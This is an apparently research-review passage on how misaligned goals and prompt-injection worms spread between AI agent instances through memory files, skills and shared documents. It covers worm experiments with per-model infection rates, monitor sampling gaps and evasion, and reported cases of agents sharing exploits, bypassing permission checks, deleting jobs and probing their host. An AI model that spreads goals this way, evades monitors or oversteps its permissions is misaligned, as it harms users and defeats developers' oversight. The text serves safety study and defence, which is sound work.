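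Suppose 50 instances read a typical note and 4% of them adopt what it suggests. If an instance with a bad habit records it one time in ten, each case produces 0.1 × 50 × 0.04 = 0.2 new ones. If an instance with an ambitious goal always tries to pass it on, each case produces 2 new ones, and one case leads to about a thousand in the tenth generation.

The stickiness argument applies to the first number, and perhaps the second, since an instance that wanted readers could choose a popular file. It doesn't apply to the third, the share of readers who adopt the goal. If readers adopted ambitious goals only 0.4% of the time, each case would again produce 0.2 new ones, and the advantage would be gone. Lower adoption is plausible because a note that proposes working against the developer is more likely to conflict with a model's training than a note about a convenient shortcut. Anderson acknowledges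 the gap, writing that it remains unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily after accounting for how often agents try to spread them.

Even the first number could be low, because an instance with a long-term goal would still have to recognise that its session will end, that others will follow, and that a note could influence them. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own instructions but rarely left themselves tasks. They had no ambitious goal, so they aren't a direct test, but their behaviour shows that an agent able to influence its successors may not do so.

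A text can also spread because it tells the reader to copy it. A reader that obeys passes on the same words, so the spread stops if someone removes the instruction. If a reader has instead adopted an ambitious goal, it can work out for itself that it should recruit others and put the message in its own words. This would make a sticky goal much harder to filter out than an instruction to copy. But the goal stops spreading if readers only carry out the task in the note without adopting the goal, because they then have no reason to recruit anyone.

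There is early evidence for the first hop. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, a 2026 post by a research fellow working with staff at the UK AI Security Institute, reports preliminary results from tests that place a model partway through a task whose earlier steps were misaligned. Leading models sometimes continue the misconduct. The post leaves open how much of this is just a willingness to play along with a role, and whether a model can also pick up the goal of influencing other models, which stickiness requires.

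Other experiments show that behaviour can spread without ambition or an instruction to copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that aligned individuals don't guarantee a safe group. These results make spread through text more credible, but they don't support the claim about ambition. If exposure is enough, the behaviours that spread furthest may be the ones that models are already inclined towards.

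Redwood Research thinks long-term goals would be "somewhat likely" to beat short-term ones, since an instance that cares only about its current score has little reason to protect its influence on later instances. But while memories consist of readable text, short-term goals seem at least as likely to win, because agents and their users keep notes that help with the work at hand. A note that serves a long-term goal has to be useful enough to keep and also avoid suspicion, whereas a shortcut that raises the current score only has to be effective.

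Short-term instances might even expose an ambitious one, since Redwood Research argues that an instance that seeks reward would readily report another if that earned it a better score. But according to the same essay, the ambitious instance could promise the others a reward for their help. Most instances want so little that the promise would be easy to keep, and they might believe it if the AIs looked capable of taking control. In this scenario the followers never adopt the goal and have no reason of their own to recruit others, so the ambitious instance has to make every offer itself or reward others for doing so.

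### Statelessness and the clean record

One objection to the whole argument is that models are stateless. Redwood Research replies that instances can change what other instances read, which may be enough to change how those instances behave. It also expects developers to give agents more lasting state, including access to work from more of the company, memories stored as numbers instead of words, and continual retraining.

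This reply shows that a channel exists, but the objection still has some force. Every new instance has the same training when it reads a note. If that training inclines the model to reject a plan to deceive its developer, the plan can spread only if each new instance accepts it despite that inclination. Retraining during use would remove this protection, because it could change the inclination itself. Very long memories might also weaken it. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes a scenario in which an agent's growing memories take it further and further from the situations it met in training, so each correction by the developers works only temporarily.

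Another objection is that if Anthropic's earlier models never tried to spread goals, even harmlessly, a somewhat more capable model in a similar setting probably won't either. Redwood Research considers this reasonable as long as recent deployments resemble the next one. But it replies that the spread of a dangerous goal depends on planning, reliability, hacking and stealth, which improve with each model. Until models have enough of these abilities, one would expect a clean record whether or not the danger is real, so that record is weak evidence about later models.

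Redwood Research also doubted that deployments would stay free of bad behaviour spreading between instances, and cited the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. A few months later, OpenAI's agents shared exploits on their hidden board during the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can therefore no longer argue that such behaviour doesn't spread in practice, though they can still argue that no long-term goal has spread this way, since Grok's persona was a character trait and the OpenAI agents were trying to get test answers.

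A developer might also argue that a goal that arises by accident is unlikely to arise just when the instance could spread it unnoticed. Redwood Research answers, much like Mowshowitz on triggers, that an instance without a good opportunity might not try, so the attempts that do occur could be concentrated where they would succeed. Redwood makes an exception for instances whose goals end with the current task. These instances can't wait for a better moment, so they may be more willing to risk getting caught. Their clumsy attempts could warn developers, but catching them wouldn't show that a more patient instance would fail.

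## The view that spreading instructions are a form of malware

Security researchers usually start with an attacker, whereas Redwood Research worries about goals that nobody planted. The attacker writes text for agents to obey and forward, much as a virus writer relies on other people's computers to run and copy a program. On this view, a model with no goals of its own can be dangerous if it readily follows instructions, and the remedy is security engineering. Experiments directly support this view, because researchers can write such a text, release it in a test network and count the agents it reaches.

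### Data that works as a command

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines "promptware" as text, images or audio engineered to behave like malware when a model reads it. It does its damage through the permissions and tools of the application around the model. The definition excludes ordinary software exploits, even in programs that contain a model.

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a search box, for example, and a carelessly written website runs them. Brodt and colleagues think this analogy understates the danger. An SQL injection mostly threatens one database, whereas a prompt injection can affect anything the application can access, such as email, a camera or a command line. The analogy also encourages people to think that a good enough filter would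 solve the problem.

In a shorter article with the same title, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect no such fix. Conventional systems keep code separate from data. A language model receives the system prompt, the user's email and a retrieved document as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its architecture stops a sentence in the document from working as a command. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, but this only makes an attack less likely to succeed. They therefore recommend assuming that some malicious text will get in and stopping the attack at a later step.

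The paper divides an attack into seven steps. The text enters the model's context (initial access), overrides its safety training (privilege escalation), and causes it to identify which files and tools it can reach (reconnaissance). The attack then remains active after the session ends (persistence), fetches new orders from the attacker (command and control), and spreads to other agents, applications or users (lateral movement). In the final step, it does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data. Attacks can skip steps, and none of the 36 studies and incidents in the paper includes all seven.

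Lateral movement occurred in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Many of the cases are demonstrations, so the increase partly reflects what researchers chose to try. The term also covers an assistant opening another app on the same device. By the paper's labels, only four of these 11 attacks spread by copying themselves from one agent to the next.

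### Stored, loaded again, passed on

To keep spreading, a payload has to repeat three steps. First, an agent stores it somewhere that outlasts the session, such as a memory file or an email archive. Later, the harness or a search puts it back into an agent's context. That agent then passes it on in a message or file that another agent reads. The payload spreads no further from an agent that stores it but never forwards it, and an agent that forwards it without storing it can spread it only until the session ends.

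Files loaded at every start matter so much because of the second phase. Brodt and colleagues distinguish between text retrieved only when a search finds it relevant and text loaded every time. A malicious email in an archive may go unread for months if the user never asks about its subject, but the same text in a file that the harness always loads will be in the context of every session. Restarting the agent would normally get rid of a bad instruction, but in this case it loads the instruction again.

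Storing the text in such a file also hides its origin. A model might not follow instructions in a stranger's chat message. But once an agent has copied that message into its own operating instructions, later instances read it alongside rules their owner wrote, with nothing to show that it came from somewhere else.

### The first worms

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Nassi's account of the two routes the worm used. In the first, an attacker's email containing the payload goes into a database that the assistant searches when it answers its user. If the search retrieves the email, the payload makes the model put private data into its reply. The reply also carries the payload into the recipient's database, where the process can repeat. In the second route, a payload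 inside an image makes the assistant forward the message to new people.

The researchers tested the worm on GPT-4, Gemini Pro and LLaVA, a model that accepts images, and used it to send spam and steal personal data. The worm already had all three phases, although the first route used the weaker kind of storage, since the payload came back only if a search retrieved it.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied teams of agents inside one application. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page from outside, and the others, such as a strategist, an editor and a writer, worked on its output in turn. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 360 pairs of user requests and attacks. When every agent could see all the messages, payloads that copied themselves succeeded more often than those that didn't, by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly threefold with GPT-3.5. When agents saw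 only part of the history, payloads that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

For data theft, copying helped the attacker in teams of three agents, but the simpler payload did better in larger teams. Data theft required several agents to do different jobs, and Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the text made this already complicated task harder.

They also found that the attacks worked less often on GPT-3.5 than on the more capable GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was no better at recognising them, but it more often garbled the payload or made some other mistake. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model had ignored it. A more capable model may therefore be both more likely to spot a malicious text and better at passing it on.

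In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, which the software chose by recency, relevance and importance. When the payload also inflated its own importance score, it reached every agent, taking about five turns in the smallest town and 11 in the largest. Without the inflated score, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero because the payload didn't come back into the agents' contexts often enough, even though they still met and talked.

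### AgentWorm

OpenClaw gives a worm much better storage because it loads an agent's instruction files at every start and lets the agent edit them. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw with a worm they later renamed AgentWorm. The figures below come from the third version of their paper, which reports an overall success rate of 63% in 2,250 trials on five models. An earlier version reported 64.5% in 1,800 trials on four models.

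In each trial, an infected agent tried to infect a clean agent by sharing a link to the attacker's web page, recommending a poisoned skill (an add-on package) from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the payload directly in a chat message. The payload also included one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the machine, wasting its computing power, or fetching further orders from the attacker.

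The infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns. A trial succeeded only if the target wrote the payload into its AGENTS.md file, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then included the payload in its reply to a routine message in a new channel. Each model was tested on each route 150 times.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Chat message | All routes |
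|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 resisted most of the worm's web pages and messages but accepted nearly all of its skills, so a model that rejects malicious messages may still install malicious software. Repeated attempts also raised the worm's success rate against Kimi-K2.5, from 22% on the first attempt to 40% by the third.

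Some agents refused the harmful task but still spread the worm. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the task in 48% of trials and passed the payload on in 55%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", and someone who looked only for harmful actions would miss them.

In all 90 further trials, the payload was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts because no agent ever removed it. The researchers also started 90 chains, each limited to five hops, to measure how far the worm would spread. It averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through chat messages, which each agent had to write afresh. These chains ran on the study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, which was also the easiest to infect, so chains on the other models would probably have been shorter. Spread through skills and web pages also depended on a package or page staying online, and taking it down would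 have stopped the spread.

A test on a second harness, Hermes Agent, gives some idea of how much automatic loading contributes to the attack's success. Hermes loads only a short description of each skill at startup and loads the rest when the agent opens the skill. The original attack relied on startup instructions and didn't work on Hermes. Zhang and colleagues then put an adapted version of the worm inside a skill, and it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for skills in OpenClaw. Hermes also scans skills for suspicious commands before installing them, so loading on demand probably explains only part of the difference.

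### From one harness to another

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed that a worm need not be tied to one harness. They tested three open-source harnesses, which they left unnamed to give the makers time to fix the problem. They first wrote a program that searches a harness's source code for places where saved text gets back into the context. It found 31, of which five led into the system prompt and 26 into the user prompt, where a person's requests normally go. Models obeyed the payload more often when it arrived in the user prompt, perhaps because they treated it as a request to act on immediately rather than as background information.

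The attack used the task lists that these harnesses check on a schedule. An agent read one malicious message in a Slack or Telegram channel and saved its content to the list. At the next check, the harness loaded the list, and the agent posted the payload to the channel, where another agent read it. Nobody had to act after the first message. The worm made three hops on each harness and also completed a three-hop chain that crossed from one harness to another. In another test, an agent with few permissions passed the payload to one that could run code, which carried out the attacker's commands.

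Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, whereas conventional security focuses most on who can change a file. A poisoned file does nothing to an agent until the harness loads it, and the damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

The study is better evidence that such chains are possible than that they are likely. It reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models by May 2026, complied 100% of the time, but it doesn't give the number of trials. It describes compliance in the two kinds of prompt only as "high" and "lower".

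### A virus in shared files

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), each simulated person had a private OpenClaw assistant that read and wrote files only when its user asked. The assistants could not message each other, so the payload spread only when people unknowingly shared files that contained it. For example, an assistant might read a poisoned report, save the payload in its memory file, and later add it to an unrelated handover note that a colleague's assistant would read.

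The payload had a slot that could hold almost any goal, from a preference for a brand of cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software. An AI agent under human supervision refined the wording for each of four models on 12 practice workflows. The researchers then stopped changing the wording and tested it on 36 new workflows, running each twice per model. Each workflow involved 3 to 12 assistants and started with a single poisoned file.

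| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Assistants that also stored enough to pass it on | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

These results depend on a server run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent each file they wrote to the server, which inserted a clean copy of the payload and returned the file, so an assistant had to remember only the goal and the instruction to use the server. In a version without the server, assistants had to reproduce everything from memory. In 60 runs of that version on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21% of assistants stored the full payload, 30% of runs reached a second hop and 12% reached a third. These runs show that the virus can spread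 without the server, though much less well. The comparison is only rough because the models were different.

Lack of exposure to infected files limited the spread more than clean assistants' resistance did. When a clean assistant read an infected file, it stored the goal between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected, partly because infected assistants often left the payload out of what they wrote.

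In three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, about half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the infections. In one run, a single widely read file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the 60 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections, so a file can contribute more to the spread than any one assistant.

### Test networks and real ones

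Making these payloads spread took a lot of work. Zha and Wang used models to generate and test wordings that would survive summarising. The search behind *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the payloads had reached a second hop in only about a fifth of runs.

This is a fair way to test the malware view, since real attackers also put in effort. The unfinished Grok search offers little reassurance, because the Luna search looked similarly unpromising at a comparable stage. But the success rates estimate what a determined attacker could achieve against particular models. They don't measure how often a careless note or a bad habit would spread, because nobody optimises those.

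The testbeds also made it easier for the worms to spread. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents on one machine and simulated the chat channels, so there was no ordinary traffic to compete with the payload and no person to object to it. They expect a real outbreak to be slower and to succeed less often at each hop. Their agents also used OpenClaw's default settings, though this may be realistic. Of 50 configuration files on GitHub that people appeared to have used, none turned on the sandbox, the only built-in control that stopped the worm from spreading in their tests.

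The projections of epidemic growth need the most caution. Zhang and colleagues imagine 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each of which meets five others per "interaction cycle", with 5% of infections cleaned up in each cycle. Early in an outbreak, each cycle then multiplies the number of infected agents by about

(1 + contacts × success rate) × (1 − share cleaned up)

With five contacts and a success rate of 63%, this is 4.15 × 0.95, or nearly 4. On these assumptions, 95% to 97% of agents end up infected, whichever model they use.

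The success rate comes from the experiments, but the five contacts per cycle are an assumption. With one contact per cycle and half of infections cleaned up, the number of infections is multiplied each cycle by 1.63 × 0.5, or about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out, as it does in the paper's projection for that case. If agents met a new agent only once every 20 cycles, the factor would be about 0.98 even if only 5% of infections were cleaned up, so the worm would slowly disappear. A cycle has no fixed length in hours or days, so the projection doesn't show how fast a real outbreak would spread.

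*Share-Borne AI Virus* measures spread instead of projecting it, and finds that assistants infected early on each passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. But the researchers designed the networks. In the large simulations, they placed most assistants within three hops of a starting point and arranged the contacts so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone. Whether a payload would spread as far through a real company's files depends on who reads which files, and none of these studies measured that.

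### Goals without an attacker

Those who fear unplanted spread can accept all these results and still object to the malware framing. Security work begins with an attacker model, which describes whom the defences must stop and what that person can do. Zhang and colleagues assume an outsider who can send messages, publish skills and host web pages, but can't touch an agent's files. An instance that has come to pursue an unintended goal already has permission to edit those files, so it can skip the first step of the kill chain. Other agents also have good reason to trust it as a source.

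The difference affects what defenders look for. Zha and Wang propose tracking text from untrusted sources and limiting what an agent can do after reading it. If the goal originated in the model's own reasoning about a trusted task, there would be no untrusted text to track. The note about the switched-off test would get past these defenses for the same reason.

Some security researchers are also concerned about models acting on their own. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe agents that completed tasks in ways their controllers didn't want, including one that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. This can happen without an attacker. But an agent that takes a bad shortcut hasn't necessarily tried to pass anything on, so such cases support only the first part of Redwood Research's argument.

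The three phases work the same way whoever wrote the text, so the worm experiments show that the channels exist and can carry a goal over several hops. They provide much less evidence about motive. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants in the shared-file study stored the attacker's goal, but only 71% stored enough of the instructions to pass it on. A line in a memory file about the user's favourite cola gives an assistant no reason of its own to recruit others, but Redwood Research expects that an ambitious goal would.

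## The view that the risk from spreading text is low today

Even people who take context-borne spread seriously may think it poses little danger yet. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who wrote such payloads themselves, judged the threat real but currently limited. Anthropic accepts that an instance of Claude could pick up a misaligned goal and try to pass it to others. In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, the company argued that somebody would probably notice before the attempt got far.

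### Why Anthropic expected to notice

Anthropic considered two kinds of text that could be dangerous if many instances read them. One is an unusual piece of a prompt that brings out misaligned behaviour. The other is a complex plan for a major incident, with steps for different instances and signals for coordinating them. Anthropic thought that the way it deploys the model would often keep either from spreading widely, or even from lasting through a single session longer than the model's context.

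Anthropic's example is an instance in Claude Code that comes across information that makes it misaligned. The instance could try to reach other sessions by pushing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something on social media. Either automated monitors or employees see the text that these channels carry. Anthropic expected that an employee would probably come across a large piece of such text if it reached hundreds of instances over a few days. The automated monitors review what agents have already done, so this argument covers only attacks that take days or do damage that the company can undo.

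Anthropic also thought the first attempts would probably be clumsy. A plan might reach too few instances to do harm but still leave evidence, or it might spread and cause behaviour that is easy to spot.

Anthropic saw two gaps and considered both small. Models might write messages that monitors can't understand, but Mythos Preview didn't seem to encode its reasoning during training, and recent models often struggled to write complex ciphers. Agents might also exchange plans on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. Anthropic rated this risk low because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview and any plan that came back into the company would face the usual oversight. Agents that planned outside might find ways around that oversight, but this seemed to require more care and strategic skill than the model usually showed.

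The point about outsiders does not hold for Anthropic's later models. A cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the generally available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards.

The rest of the argument is strongest for text that looks out of place. An employee who read the note about the switched-off test would see ordinary advice and might well leave it there. But such a note is much less dangerous than a plan for a major incident, so Anthropic's argument is strongest for the most dangerous text, provided that nobody can disguise the plan or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

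### Why an attacker might not bother with a worm

Attackers may also have little incentive to make text that spreads, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent can already attack it directly. A payload that must also copy itself has more ways to fail. Lee and Tiwari found that copying made data theft less successful in their larger teams of agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for the payload's wording took thousands of test jobs.

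Suppose that a direct attack works on 60% of the agents that receive it, and a self-copying version on only 30%. Let R be the average number of further agents that each affected agent infects. If R is below one, each initial success leads to 1 ÷ (1 − R) affected agents in total, so the two versions do equally well when

0.30 ÷ (1 − R) = 0.60

This gives R = 0.5. Below that, copying makes the attack less effective. Even somewhat above it, the attacker might do just as well by sending the direct version to more agents.

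Copying is more useful when the attacker can't contact the target, as with the private assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. If R is above one, the infection also keeps growing after the attacker stops sending anything. The efficiency argument is therefore much stronger for agents that read email from strangers than for agents deep inside a company. It doesn't apply to goals that arise by accident, because then nobody is choosing between methods of attack.

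Anthropic makes a related argument in a passage about biological weapons in its August risk report. According to the commentary, the company reasons that anyone able to hijack its agents at scale through prompt injection would have a strong financial motive to use them for free computing. No significant operation of this kind is known to have succeeded, which suggests that the practical barriers are high. This is only modest evidence, because a thief who took a little computing from each of many agents would have every reason to hide the theft.

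### Claims 4 and 5 of the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It divides the main misalignment risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to expect, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. The unknown kinds count only if they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic breaks each part down in the same way:

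risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Claim 4, which covers the first two factors for the context-dependent kind, is that "Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low". Anthropic gives reasons similar to those for pervasive misalignment, such as experience with earlier models, but is less confident in them because rare behaviour is harder to find. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

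Claim 5, which covers the third factor, is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from both known and context-dependent misalignment. For most reversible harm inside the company, Anthropic argues that a model that tries something harmful will probably try more than once, and that many of the attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors. The monitors will probably catch at least one attempt, and the company will then be able to limit the damage. For irreversible harm, Anthropic concentrates on self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployments, and argues that it would probably stop either in time. It is less confident about stopping harm from customers' use of its models, but considers a catastrophe there less likely to begin with.

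A calculation in the April update supports the first of the four steps. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with the same probability. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when that probability is 1/n, and for large n this maximum is about 37%. Anthropic concludes that, at least 63% of the time, the model will attack either never or more than once.

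This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 63% includes the cases with no attack at all. At the same rate, if any attack happens, the chance that it is the only one is 0.37 ÷ 0.63, or about 58%. If the expected number of attacks over the whole deployment is only 0.1, that chance rises to about 95%. The rarer the misalignment, the less Anthropic can count on a second attempt to reveal it. If a goal led one instance to recruit others, there would be many attempts, which would make the goal easier to catch, but the attempts would no longer be independent and could all come within a few hours.

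Despite these arguments, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the cybersecurity commentary, the main one was a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets on the internet. Anthropic thought its arguments still supported "very low" but had become less certain of them. The incidents involved attacks on outside systems, not goals passing between instances, so the new rating doesn't mean Anthropic has become more worried about spread.

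### Is rare misalignment much safer?

Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, and suggests it might be more dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 4 is probably true if only active catastrophic harm counts, but says the arguments for it seem weak and amount mostly to Anthropic's experience so far. Mowshowitz also questions whether a dangerous form of misalignment would look any different from the minor kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If they looked the same, people might catch an attempt and still not act on it.

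Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. In its report, it expresses less confidence in Claim 4 than in the matching claim about pervasive misalignment, and it acknowledges that some context-dependent forms of misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

The distinction is harder to maintain when a goal can spread. A goal that had spread through a shared file would affect a wide range of work, but a fresh instance in a test would still behave well. Much of Anthropic's case against unknown pervasive misalignment rests on its training methods and test results, which would not reveal such a goal. If pervasive misalignment went undetected, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

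People who think about extreme risks also disagree about how much rare misalignment matters. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, argues that misalignment could carry a more than 10% risk of existential catastrophe even if AIs do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, and that rare bad goals make such an outcome more likely, though probably by less than a factor of two. Deployment-time spread is one way rare misalignment could lead to consistent misalignment.

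### Would somebody really notice?

The monitoring argument could fail with today's models if the spread happens in traffic that nobody monitors. The cybersecurity commentary lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the company checks. One monitor covers everything that agents in common harnesses write when they use extended reasoning, but not their prompts. It could detect an agent writing a payload into a file, but not the payload in the next agent's context. A second monitor, which also covers prompts, checks 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest.

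Suppose a goal has spread to 300 instances, and each produces one exchange that would reveal it. At a sampling rate of 25%, the second monitor would almost certainly sample at least one of these exchanges. At 0.2%, the chance is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%, and at 0.02% it is about 6%. More such exchanges would raise the chance, but the monitor would also have to recognise a revealing exchange when it sampled one.

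Some agents have run without any monitoring. Anthropic disclosed one such incident in August. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with permission checks turned off, and one subagent deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. New controls would very likely have prevented the bypass of permission checks, although monitoring still doesn't cover all employees. No goal spread between agents in this case, but outdated instructions still caused trouble where no one was monitoring.

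Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, because the company was slow to discover that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Because these cases occurred in tests rather than everyday work inside the company, they don't measure how well its internal monitors perform. But according to the April argument, somebody would notice within days, and the January case took about seven months to find. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad, which suggests that Anthropic can find such behaviour once it knows what to look for.

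Anderson worries about correlated failure and thinks people underestimate it. His worry applies to the monitors too, since they are Claude models. Even if the monitors worked, a sudden failure of many agents would set off many alarms. Human reviewers normally see only about 50 cases a week, so a fast attack could be over before they reached it.

Redwood Research is less worried about what the monitors can recognise. Its main reservation about the April analysis is that agents might pass on a bad tendency through text that looks innocent, though it calls this reservation minor and speculative. It expects any tendency current models spread this way would be not very serious, or would lead to behaviour people could spot.

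### How long the capability argument can last

Anthropic can fix many of the gaps in its monitoring by logging and checking more work, but it can't keep later models from becoming better at planning. Much of its case relies on models being bad at hiding their plans. Claim 1 of the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

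The monitors also rely on models' limited ability to plan an attack without writing down their reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who stood in for a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A model that could work out such an attack without writing down its reasoning would be much harder to catch, even if Anthropic checked every transcript.

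Redwood Research called the April analysis of spread largely good. It largely agreed that Mythos Preview lacked the skill to go unnoticed for long, but expected this limitation to disappear soon. Anthropic would then need another argument, which Redwood thinks would probably require better controls and tests specifically for spread after release, and perhaps better alignment.

Redwood also complained that the analysis seemed "ad hoc", because Anthropic didn't mention it again in its overall risk assessment. Redwood proposed adding spread between instances as a separate pathway, since misalignment can spread without a rogue deployment. It also wanted Anthropic to consider in the overall assessment whether a model's motivations would remain stable during use, instead of assuming they would stay as they were at release.

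The August report added two pathways to April's six, one about undermining research at other AI developers and one about undermining decisions in major governments. Spread between instances is not one of the eight pathways, and none of the report's eight main claims is specifically about it.

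## Do instructions keep their content as they pass between agents?

The worms in the malware experiments mostly carried fixed tasks. A goal or belief is harder to transmit, because each agent may put it into its own words and change the meaning. A payload could then reach hundreds of agents but lose its original goal along the way. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how much of the original content survives, one using openly stated ideas and instructions and the other using a bias hidden behind a number.

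### A team of six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. Their first experiment put six agents on a programming project. Five were ordinary coding agents that took tasks from a queue, worked on shared files, sent each other private messages and kept their own memory files. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an ideology and the drive to spread it. Each agent ran for 30 turns.

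Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were AI supremacy over humans and national supremacy, for which the researchers averaged results for China, the United States and Germany. To find wording that spread well, they had the model Kimi K2.5 rewrite a pool of candidate prompts, tested each version on a fresh team, and kept the best for the next round. They typically ran nine rounds. They used an open-weight model because Claude models refused to do the rewriting.

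At the end of a run, each of the five clean agents received a warning that its context was about to be wiped and had one more turn to record what was important to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3, with only a 3 counting as infection. An agent that repeated a story about whales scored 1, and it had to add its own arguments or projects to score 3. The researchers considered judging the agents' messages instead, but agents sometimes endorsed an idea in conversation without adopting it.

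This is a demanding test of whether an agent has understood an idea, but a weaker test of whether the agent would act on it later, because the agents never started another session.

The harmless ideologies spread on nearly every model. The exception was AI welfare on DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents didn't write the ideology into memory. The researchers attribute this mainly to limited ability, so it probably wasn't resistance. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

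In the runs above, the sixth agent could message all five others. In a second arrangement, it could message only one agent, which could message the other four. Far fewer agents adopted the ideology in the second arrangement because the middle agent usually failed to pass it on, though it succeeded in some trials. The payloads had evolved in fully connected teams, where a prompt could score well by persuading five agents directly. The first arrangement therefore mostly shows how one very persistent agent can influence agents it messages directly.

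The colleagues did change their behaviour. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, they wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact researchers, but they had no email. In a run where Gemini 3 Flash agents were exposed to an AI supremacy ideology, agents abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to copy the ideology into other files. Agents with harmful ideologies also often discussed converting or "purging" those that hadn't joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, though in one trial out of 20 an agent went as far as probing the cloud machine it was running on.

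### A chain of short meetings

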